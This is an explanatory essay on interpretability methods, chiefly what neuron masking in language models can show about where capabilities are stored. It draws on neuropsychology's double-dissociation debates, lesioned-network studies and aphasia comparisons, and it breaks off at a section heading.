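# Neuron masking as evidence of where a language model's capabilities are stored

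## What masking a neuron does, and what localisation can mean

Neuron masking is a technique from interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. Researchers override the activations of a few chosen neurons in a large language model, usually by setting them to zero, and record how the model's answers change. If the model then scores lower on an arithmetic test but not on a grammar test, they often conclude that they have localised arithmetic to those neurons. "Localised" can refer to several claims, and masking supports some of them much better than others.

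Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. The neurons are the hidden units of this block. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

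### One neuron, with numbers

Most recent open models use gated neurons, whose arithmetic Gerstner and Schütze (2025) set out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Each neuron has three fixed weight vectors. Two of them take readings from the normalised residual stream x, each reading being a dot product: the gate vector gives g = w_gate · x, and the up vector gives u = w_up · x. The activation is

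a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w_out is its column of the block's down-projection matrix. The three vectors are fixed after training, so only the activation varies from token to token.

A residual stream usually has several thousand coordinates, but this example uses three. The stream enters the block as (2, 1, 0), and the neuron's gate reading is 3 and its up reading is 0.7. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so a is 2.86 × 0.7, or about 2. With an output vector of (0.5, 0, −1), the neuron adds (1, 0, −2). If all the other neurons in the block together add (0, 1, 1), the stream leaves as (3, 2, −1). Setting a to zero removes only the neuron's (1, 0, −2), so the stream leaves as (2, 2, 1). *Language Models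 Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) likewise describes zeroing as taking one neuron's output weights out of the sum while leaving the other neurons in the layer unchanged.

Masking a neuron also changes the input to later layers. Ignoring normalisation, a later neuron with gate vector (0, 0, 1) had a gate reading of −1 before the mask and has a reading of 1 after it, so it may switch on. The final score therefore reflects both the missing contribution and the resulting changes in later layers. The effect also depends on the token. The mask does almost nothing where the activation was already near zero. Where the up reading is −0.7, the activation is −2, so the neuron subtracts twice its output vector and the mask undoes the subtraction. Replacing the activation with an average value or a value from another prompt, instead of zero, can give quite different results.

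Researchers have long disputed whether it makes sense to mask single neurons, since many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This makes it plausible that a small set of neurons matters a great deal on any given prompt. It doesn't show that 92% of the neurons are dispensable, because they selected the weakest activations afresh for each pass.

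### The usual pipeline

A masking study normally begins with a contrast dataset, which is two sets of prompts that differ in the capability being studied and, ideally, in little else. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for the units behind theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about photographs that no longer match the scene. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used minimal pairs such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, where a small change to the prompt changes the right answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, sampled several answers to each of a set of trivia questions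 and compared the correct answers with the hallucinated ones.

Next the researchers score every neuron. The simplest score is the difference in its activation between the two sets. Jamaa and colleagues used this idea in a localiser borrowed from brain imaging. It takes little compute, but a neuron can be far more active on one set without affecting the answer. Gradient scores are meant to fix this. Han and colleagues multiplied each neuron's change in activation by the rate at which the logit margin (the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong one's) changes with that activation. If the activation differs by 1.5 between the two prompts and the margin moves by 0.3 per unit, swapping the activation is estimated to change the margin by 0.45. The calculation covers all neurons at once, but it assumes that the margin changes linearly with activation and can be wrong where that assumption fails.

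Gao and colleagues instead used a sparse probe. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and trained a simple classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was a hallucination. The training included a penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.02 neurons per thousand, or roughly nine in total, kept nonzero weights. A classifier using only these neurons was right 70.1% of the time on held-out trivia, against 56.1% for one using the same number of random neurons. These accuracies measure prediction and don't show what intervening on the neurons would do.

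The researchers then mask the highest-ranked neurons, using a cut-off they choose. Han and colleagues masked the top 0.1% (and checked other values from 0.05% to 5%), while Jamaa and colleagues masked the top 1%. Finally, the researchers compare scores on the target benchmark with scores on a control benchmark that measures something else, and with scores after masking an equal number of control neurons.

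Jamaa and colleagues' results show why that last step matters. Across 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, zeroing the top-ranked units did no more damage to performance on the target benchmarks than zeroing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the *least* active units did significantly more damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units selected by the arithmetic contrast did more damage than zeroing those selected by the theory-of-mind contrast. The units were outputs of whole transformer layers, not feed-forward neurons, so this was not a direct test of neuron masking. But anyone who had compared only the scores before and after masking the top units could have mistaken a drop for evidence that the capability was localised in those units.

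### Six claims under one word

If the comparisons come out well, the weakest conclusion is that the set *influences* the behaviour, meaning that changing its activations changes the score more than the same change to random neurons does. Masking with control neurons tests this, and so does turning activations up and down. Gao and colleagues multiplied their neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and found that models generally accepted false premises and followed harmful instructions more often as the factor rose. Such a result holds for the prompts and the intervention that the researchers tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the ablation of a circuit (a sub-network thought to carry out a task) as evidence of an intervention effect, "not yet a unique localisation".

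A set of neurons is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the set loses its normal activations, and *sufficient* if the behaviour remains when the set is kept and its neighbours are masked. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) test for both by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. On a given prompt, a set counts as necessary if zeroing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if zeroing all the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that matter on a large share of all prompts, produces a divergence of at most 0.2. They also check that zeroing the layers disrupts the model's predictions,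 since otherwise any set would pass as sufficient.

One of their sets consists of six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons gave almost none. Keeping only the six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. This is strong evidence, though "sufficient" here assumes that attention and the other 26 layers run as usual. Keeping only the four general neurons gave 3.15, less than the 4.99 from zeroing the six alone, even though this mask removes the six as well. The damage from a mask therefore does not measure how much the masked neurons contributed, presumably because the neurons left running can push the answer further from the original.

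A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with logic gates. If component C fires when either A or B does, masking only one of them doesn't stop C, although either is enough to make it fire. If C needs both, masking either one stops it, although neither is enough alone. They recommend testing with pairs of prompts. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests necessity, and copying normal activations into the altered run tests sufficiency.

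None of this shows that the set is *specific*, meaning that it matters much more for the target than for other things. Testing specificity requires control benchmarks, preferably many. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in language, formal, social and physical reasoning. Replacing the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. But an average can hide severe damage to a single control task. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a stricter measure for attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). It takes the damage to the target and subtracts the largest damage to any other family of prompts. Studies can easily omit a test of specificity. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises earlier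 work for inferring a "language network" from the fall in performance after zeroing supposed language neurons. The selection method may have picked outlier neurons whose removal harms performance for reasons unrelated to language.

Calling a set "the neurons for arithmetic" also suggests that it is the *only* such set. Testing this means searching again, with other data or another method, for a different set that performs the same function. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two sub-networks that both score perfectly on a standard task, working out from a sentence which of two people receives something, but share only 4.1% of their parts. Sparse probes are especially likely to miss such alternatives, because when several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest. A short list of neurons may therefore be short because of the penalty.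 *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Gao and colleagues, found that the selected neurons belonged to clusters of highly correlated ones. It concludes that neither good prediction from a few neurons nor a causal effect establishes a unique location.

### Necessity and storage

The strongest claim, the storage claim, is that the neurons hold the content of the capability, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or the procedure for carrying a digit. If a computer has two hard disks, each with its own power cable, cutting one cable makes the files on that disk unreadable and leaves the other disk's files readable. The cable is necessary for reading those files and specific to them, but the files are stored on the disk.

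A transformer stores what it has learned in its weights. Masking a neuron overrides its activation, which lasts for a single run, and leaves the weights unchanged. The neuron might store part of a fact, with gate and up vectors that respond to "capital of France" and an output vector that favours "Paris". It might instead pass on what earlier layers have retrieved, or supply a steady signal that later layers need to answer any question. Masking it could lower a geography score in all of these cases.

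Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, seems to have found neurons that supply a steady signal. He selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on ten two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing them cut the logit margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when he replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin did not change. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so they could hardly have carried information about which capital was right. The test covered only ten questions and one small model, but one case is enough to show that a set of neurons can pass the random-neuron control with no sign of holding the answer.

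A test of storage therefore has to vary the content and check whether the answer changes with it. Quirke tried this with attention heads that mattered for arithmetic on clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. But when he moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, slightly less than the 1.34 rise when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head therefore carried something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add that could be transferred to other prompts.

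The difference matters most to people who want to change or audit a model. Deleting someone's phone number means changing the weights that hold it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained invented personal data into known weights and found that existing deletion methods targeted those weights barely better than chance, and that much of the data could resurface after further training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that 85% of 398 models put through deletion kept more internal access to the target knowledge than a model trained without it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, located 652 facts in the model GPT-J by restoring activations, then rewrote the facts at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and knowing where the fact had been located raised that only to 94.8%. An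 auditor who masks a few neurons and sees a hazardous-knowledge score collapse has a similar problem, because the knowledge may still be in the weights and reachable by another route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats localisation as a starting point because transformers can represent the same information in many components.

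## What follows from a loss on one task and not another

Most claims that a capability is stored in a few neurons rest on selective loss, where masking those neurons lowers the score on a target benchmark but leaves the score on a control benchmark roughly unchanged. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have drawn conclusions from this kind of evidence for more than a century and have long disagreed about how much it proves. Their arguments concern patterns of scores, so most also apply to masked language models.

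### Single and double dissociation

A patient who fails one task after an injury but still manages another shows a single dissociation. When another patient shows the reverse, the two cases form a double dissociation. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955, in a discussion of the temporal lobes. Damage to both lobes impairs visual discrimination, and Teuber asked whether vision was therefore their specific function. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) divides his question into whether other areas also take part in visual discrimination and whether the temporal lobes also do other things.

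Teuber thought that when damage to the temporal lobes impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch, this doesn't settle whether the lobes do anything besides visual discrimination. Both abilities might depend on the lobes, and the visual one might be easier to damage. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats had shown how this could happen. Rats lost the habit of running a complex maze after damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze with as much as half of the cortex damaged. Whichever area Lashley destroyed would therefore have looked specific to complex mazes.

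Teuber therefore asked for a second injury, elsewhere in the brain, that impairs touch and spares vision. Such an injury would show that touch isn't simply the sturdier ability. He called this pattern, a double dissociation, "what is needed for conclusive proof", which later writers found too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically, and later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

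Two patients with memory problems show how the reverse case can change a theory. After surgery on his temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, HM had lost something else that long-term storage needs. The patient KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. He shouldn't have been able to do so if short-term memory were the only route into long-term memory, so theorists added a second route.

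In many pairs of benchmarks, as in HM's two tasks, one requires everything the other does and something more. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses such a pair to study small recurrent networks. One task is to compare two stimuli, and the other is to make the same comparison after a delay, which also requires working memory. Damage to the memory component alone would harm only the delayed task, although both tasks use the same machinery for comparing. Similarly, a mask that lowers scores on arithmetic word problems but not on a grammar test may have removed something that word problems require in addition to reading, though not necessarily arithmetic.

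Researchers who mask neurons have some advantages over neuropsychologists. According to Davies, studies of patients assume that all the patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries and that an injury removes components without adding new ones. Two masks applied to one model start from identical weights, so the first assumption holds exactly. The researchers also know precisely which neurons each mask covers and can measure the intact model. The assumption that damage only removes components is less secure, since later layers may respond to a mask in ways they never would in normal use.

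### How a general loss can look selective

In a 1988 book on neuropsychology, Tim Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for a dissociation that comes from a difference in difficulty between tasks. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This can be explained without separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read and a weakened system will fail on them sooner.

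The same thing can happen with benchmarks. Suppose that a single ability determines a model's score on two multiple-choice tests, each with four options per question:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The 0.25 is the score from guessing. The easy test has a difficulty of −2 and the hard test has a difficulty of 2. The unmasked model has an ability of 3. A mild mask lowers this to 1.5, and a severe mask lowers it to −4.

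| Condition | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 3 | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| Mild mask | 1.5 | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| Severe mask | −4 | 33.9% | 25.2% |

The mild mask lowers the model's score by 26.5 points on the hard test and 1.7 on the easy one, even though the model has only one ability to lose. A model close to the ceiling on a test can lose a good deal of ability before its score falls much. The loss would therefore look selective if the hard test were the target benchmark and the easy test were the control. A significance test wouldn't help, because the two drops do differ in size.

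Anyone who knew the formula could convert the scores back to abilities and find the same loss of 1.5 on both tests. Real benchmarks don't come with a known formula, and scores near the ceiling are a poor measure of ability anyway because they depend on so few errors. On an easy test of 200 questions, the unmasked model would get about one wrong and the masked model about four.

The capability that a mask seems to remove can also depend on the model. In a weaker model with an ability of −1, the same 1.5 drop in ability would lower the score on the easy test from 79.8% to 53.3%, but on the hard test only from 28.6% to 25.8%. The mask would now seem to have removed whatever the easy test measures.

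A double dissociation, in the loose sense that two masks have opposite patterns of harm, doesn't rule out a single ability behind both tests either. The mild mask lowers the hard test score more, while the severe mask lowers the easy test score more. Under the severe mask, the easy test falls by 65.6 points and the hard test by only 54.6, because the hard test has almost reached the guessing rate and can't fall much further. Similarly, Shallice described how two patients with different amounts of damage to one system can show opposite dissociations if one task withstands moderate damage and then collapses while another declines steadily.

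### What a crossed pattern adds

Shallice's remedy was to compare the two patients on each task instead of the two tasks within each patient. For masks, this means looking for a crossed pattern, in which mask S gives a lower score than mask T on test A and a higher score on test B. The masks in the table don't show this pattern, since the severe mask gives the lower score on both tests.

Suppose instead that S leaves the model with 60% on A and 90% on B, while T leaves it with 80% on A and 75% on B. If both scores depend only on one ability, and neither ever falls as that ability rises, then S must have left the model with less of it than T did, because the score on A is lower under S. The score on B should then be no higher under S than under T, but it is 15 points higher. So no single ability of this kind fits the results. This is true whatever the exact shape of the curves, so ceilings,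 guessing rates and differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern.

Psychologists call this state-trace reasoning, after a plot that has one point for each condition, with the score on A on one axis and the score on B on the other. If a single ability drives both scores, the points lie on a line that never slopes downwards. Crossed masks give two points that can't both lie on such a line.

The argument assumes that more ability never lowers a score. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that a single process might help one task and hinder another. For example, a model's tendency to answer "yes" would raise its score on a test where most of the right answers are "yes" and lower it where most are "no", so two masks that shifted this tendency by different amounts could produce crossed scores. Dunn and Kirsner therefore looked for a *reversed association*, in which the two scores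 rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. In a reply to Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern as a stronger version of double dissociation that is sufficient to infer at least two processes.

In a masking study, the unmasked model can serve as the extra condition. Suppose it scores 95% on both tasks A and B, mask S lowers both scores, and replacing S with mask T raises the score on A but lowers the score on B further. If the scores on B are plotted against the scores on A, no curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points, so a simple tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the results.

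A single cause can still produce a double dissociation if performance is best at some middle value. Davies describes simulations by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which changing one setting, the gain on the inputs to a network's hidden units, had this effect. They trained the network with the gain at 1. Lowering the gain made the network do better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned, and raising it made the network do better on the exceptions. Two masks that pushed some general property of a language model in opposite directions might have the same effect. A researcher can check for this by applying each mask at several strengths to see whether the scores change in a consistent direction, and by measuring general quantities such as the size of the residual stream.

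### Plaut's lesioned network

Even when a crossed pattern shows that two things can go wrong independently, they needn't be the two things the tests are named after. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients with reading disorders. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Because the scores cross, a difference in difficulty can't account for them, but they don't establish that the brain has separate components for abstract and concrete words.

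In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained the same kind of result from a network with no such components. The network, from earlier work with Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 words. It had units for spelling, features of meaning and sounds. A layer of hidden units carried activity from spelling to meaning, and a group of "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units until the pattern settled. Every word used both pathways. The designers gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, but built in no other difference between them.

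Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words and did much less harm to its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. The forward pathway makes a first approximation to a word's meaning, and the clean-up pathway then pulls it towards a meaning the network has learned. During training, the network develops a stronger pull towards the meanings of concrete words because they have many features that tend to occur together. It can therefore read concrete words correctly even after a poor first approximation, but it has more trouble with them when the clean-up pathway is damaged. Abstract words depend more on the first approximation because the clean-up pathway does less to correct it.

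Masking can produce crossed scores even when two tests use the same components. Suppose the ability that test A draws on is 0.7x + 0.3y, and the ability that test B draws on is 0.3x + 0.7y, where x and y are the strengths of two components. Both components start at 3 and both tests have a difficulty of 2, so by the earlier formula the unmasked model scores 79.8% on each. A mask that lowers x to 1 reduces the scores to 55.1% on A and 69.9% on B, while a mask that lowers y to 1 reduces them to 69.9% on A and 55.1% on B.

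Bullinaria replies that Plaut's result is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. The two sites of damage do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and he thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them "modules", a word he would prefer researchers to avoid. This seems right. Someone who knew only the effects of the damage could correctly conclude that the two pathways do different work, but would be wrong to call them the abstract-word pathway and the concrete-word pathway, because one makes approximations and the other refines them.

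The same caution applies to language models. Han and colleagues masked neurons that they had selected for language tasks, which lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. When they read the models' output, they found that masking the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact, whereas masking neurons selected for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is good evidence that the two sets of neurons have different functions. However, "language" and "physical reasoning" are the names of the tasks that the researchers used to find the neurons, and may not accurately describe what the neurons do.

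Separate sets of neurons may also result from where the researchers draw the boundaries. Shallice pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation if one can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other the reverse, even though the cells involved belong to one continuous map. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose parts the researchers knew, and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules. Researchers who later damaged a simulated microprocessor had much the same problem.

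A loss on one task and not another does not establish that the masked neurons store the lost capability, even if masking a different set of neurons produces the opposite loss. In a computer with two hard disks, cutting the power cable to either disk makes only that disk's files unreadable. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the cables don't store any files.

### Random damage and searching for the right case

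Plaut chose where to damage his network, while Kim Plunkett and colleagues asked whether random damage would be enough to produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism are just the tails of a bell curve. If researchers randomly damage enough copies of the network, a few will by chance lose mostly one kind of item and a few will lose mostly another.

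Davies gives the figures from a larger version of the experiment, which Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow published in 2006. Their network produced the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1% of the connections from each. Under their strictest definition, a copy showed a dissociation if it kept at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of word and at most 50% on another. By this definition, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one did the reverse.

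How much this weakens the inference depends on how the researchers found their case. Davies estimates that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million, which is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). A double dissociation would therefore be remarkable in a pair chosen beforehand, but unsurprising if someone searched all 13,720 copies and reported the best pair. A study that scores hundreds of thousands of neurons and masks the top few has also searched, so its masks need testing on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

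Davies uses Bayes' theorem to compare explanations. Finding a result multiplies the odds in favour of separate components by the probability of that result if they exist, divided by its probability if they don't. If a crossed pattern would turn up 40% of the time with separate components and 10% of the time without them, finding one makes the odds four times as high. If the search was so wide that it would almost certainly have found a crossed pattern either way, finding one barely changes the odds. The relative frequency of the two dissociations is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow note that a single route makes one much more common than the other, as in their 126 cases against one, while accounts with separate modules don't predict such an imbalance.

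Bullinaria has a different objection to random-damage results. He and Nick Chater found that double dissociations appear easily in small networks, where one hidden unit can matter enough to act as a module by itself. As the networks grew and the work spread over more units, the double dissociations became single ones. In one of Bullinaria's comparisons, a network with 30 hidden units had many individual contributions larger than the total input to the output unit they fed, while a network with 100 had very few. Avoiding these effects could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task.

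A large language model may spread its work unevenly even though it has far more neurons than any of these networks. In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons account for much of the prediction of what follows "an". Bullinaria's advice to compare each unit's contribution with the total is therefore more useful than reasoning from the model's size.

He also describes an exception to his rule. A network learns items faster, and keeps them longer under damage, when they are frequent or follow a regular pattern. If researchers compare frequent irregular items with rare regular ones, frequency favors one group and regularity favors the other, and general damage to a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation. Which items the network lost sooner depended partly on whether he removed hidden units or connections. Benchmarks for language models may well contain similar mixtures. Questions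 about capital cities cover arbitrary facts that appear often in training text, while long addition problems are individually rare but follow a rule.

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected to the whole practice in 2001, arguing that the search for dissociations takes modules for granted and that theorists have never agreed on what would count as a pure case. When a patient has some trouble with the supposedly spared task, theorists can always look for a purer patient. Davies answers that neuropsychologists compare explanations, as other scientists do, and don't need a rule for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Network models have helped by giving them more explanations to compare.

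Davies's answer addresses the complaint about logic but not the one about picking cases. A researcher whose mask also lowers performance on the control benchmark can choose another control, or mask fewer neurons, until the drop disappears. Choosing the controls and the size of the mask in advance would prevent this.

### Comparing damaged models with patients

Some researchers have recently taken the comparison with brain injury literally and looked for language models that break down in the same way as people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Clinicians have long recorded the symptoms of aphasia and the injuries that cause them. If a damaged model had the same symptoms as a known type of patient, researchers might be able to use the clinical record to check what the damaged part of the model does.

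Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made the broadest such comparison in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They took five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and damaged weights rather than neuron activations, setting a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero at a time. The damaged models answered 20 prompts that tested whether they could describe scenes, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from a clinical archive for comparison, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

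Damage to the attention matrices produced symptoms about as often as damage to the feed-forward matrices (in 56.8% and 59.4% of outputs), but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. The straight-line distance between the two lists of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points on average, or 8.05 when the researchers zeroed the whole matrix. The difference persisted when they compared lesions that had caused similar numbers of symptoms, with a distance of 4.60 points.

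That last comparison resembles the state-trace argument. If every symptom became more common as general damage increased, two lesions with the same total number of symptoms should also have the same mix, and these didn't. That assumption about symptoms may be wrong, because some can become rarer as damage grows. A lightly damaged model may write confused sentences, for example, while a badly damaged one writes only "the, the, the". Roll and colleagues therefore also matched lesions by how much they changed the next-token probabilities and the model's final internal state. The median distance was then about 27 points, although this figure comes from single pairs of lesions tested on 20 prompts each and must include a lot of noise. The evidence favours a real difference between attention and feed-forward layers, but we can conclude little from it about small sets of neurons.

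The damaged models' language problems were mostly unlike those of patients. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the clinical texts but 14.4% of the models' outputs, and difficulty in finding words in 22.2% of the clinical texts but 0.3% of the outputs. Models got stuck in repetition more often, in 43.4% of outputs against 10.9% of the clinical texts, but this depends heavily on how the researchers sample the text, and in one test it vanished when they penalised repetition. In a subset scored by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome and none of the 255 model texts did. Some lesions did produce symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than another, which agrees with earlier reports of human-like aphasias in models. Roll and colleagues argue that such matches hide larger differences in which symptoms occur and which occur together.

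Removing a set of attention heads may produce an impairment on one prompt but not another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal made a classifier assign a model's answer to a particular impairment. It ran separate searches for two tasks, telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich. Across nine pairs of lesions, with one lesion per task in each pair, only one of the 18 lesions produced the intended impairment on both tasks. Removing only the heads shared by both lesions in a pair never did. If an impairment appears only when the model talks about Cinderella, calling it "Broca's aphasia" implies a more general deficit than the evidence supports.

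Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, went further by using patients' brain scans in a method they call the Brain-LLM Unified Model. Their database covers 410 people with aphasia after a stroke, of whom 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They used these data to build a statistical model that predicts damage in 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors, such as saying a related word or a distorted one. It explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region.

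They then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, gave it the patients' tests, and fed its error proportions into the statistical model, which produced a predicted brain injury for the language model. To check the prediction, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the language model's and averaged their real injuries. This average resembled the prediction more closely than the average injury of five random patients did in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.073 for naming and 0.081 for sentence completion.

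The check is weaker than it looks, because the same list of errors both produces the predicted injury and selects the five patients it is compared with. The statistical model learned from those patients which injuries tend to go with such errors, so any error list within the human range, even an invented one, should produce agreement above chance. Running invented lists through the procedure would show how much of the 67% and 68% depends on language models. The paper also calculates its very small p-values as if thousands of conditions were independent, although they all come from one model and one pool of patients. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

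Fridriksson and colleagues also found that errors of meaning pointed to the brain's ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with meaning, and errors of sound to its dorsal stream. They acknowledge that this division may come from the patients used to build the statistical model, and that behavioural agreement doesn't imply that the brain and the language model work in the same way. Errors of meaning peaked when they disturbed layers 8 to 20 of the language model's 40. This result, which didn't require a brain scan, bears most directly on how the language model itself is organised.

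Clinical data can still show whether an automatic scorer labels errors as a clinician would. Fridriksson and colleagues' scorer, for example, agreed with human raters more than 97% of the time. Clinical data can also refute a claim that a damaged model has the symptoms of some type of patient, but they can't confirm that the damaged part of the model holds a particular function. Plaut's network reproduced the opposite impairments of two real patients without separate components for abstract and concrete words. A model could also have well-separated components and fail in ways that no patient has.

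*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) instead uses the comparison to find out whether stages of human language processing are separable. It starts from something a model is known to lack, predicts which kinds of human error the model should therefore fail to match, and tests the prediction on clinical data. This method doesn't require locating a capability inside the model.

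## Masking studies that report selective loss

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that language models contain "knowledge neurons", which store particular facts such as the capital of France. Their study, like many later ones, scored neurons by their effect on an answer, changed the activations of the highest-scoring ones and looked for a matching change in behaviour.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method picks neurons using integrated gradients, which estimate what the model would lose without a given neuron. The researcher raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, measuring at each step how fast the probability of the right answer changes. The score is the average rate multiplied by the normal activation. If the normal activation is 2 and the rate averages 0.1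 over the first half of the rise and 0.3 over the second, the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A score based on a single gradient would assume a constant rate. The method then keeps the neurons that score highly on the most prompts.

These neurons can matter for more than single facts. Li and colleagues used the method to choose 100 neurons in LLaMA 2-7B for each of four broader tasks. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 23.7% of its original value on classifying names, 16.1% on judging sentiment and 9.4% on identifying phrases. Zeroing 100 random neurons never lowered accuracy. On the fourth task, answering commonsense questions, zeroing the chosen neurons raised accuracy.

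Results like these can support a good argument for localisation. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron is a natural place for a model to store something it needs only in certain contexts. If models work this way, a few neurons should predict a behaviour, and changing them should change that behaviour without harming unrelated abilities. Random neurons should neither predict the behaviour nor affect it when changed. Each result alone could have another explanation, but if all of them appeared together in several models, it would be hard to deny that the neurons do something specific to that behaviour. The main studies differ in which of these results they report.

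### Predicting and scaling hallucinations

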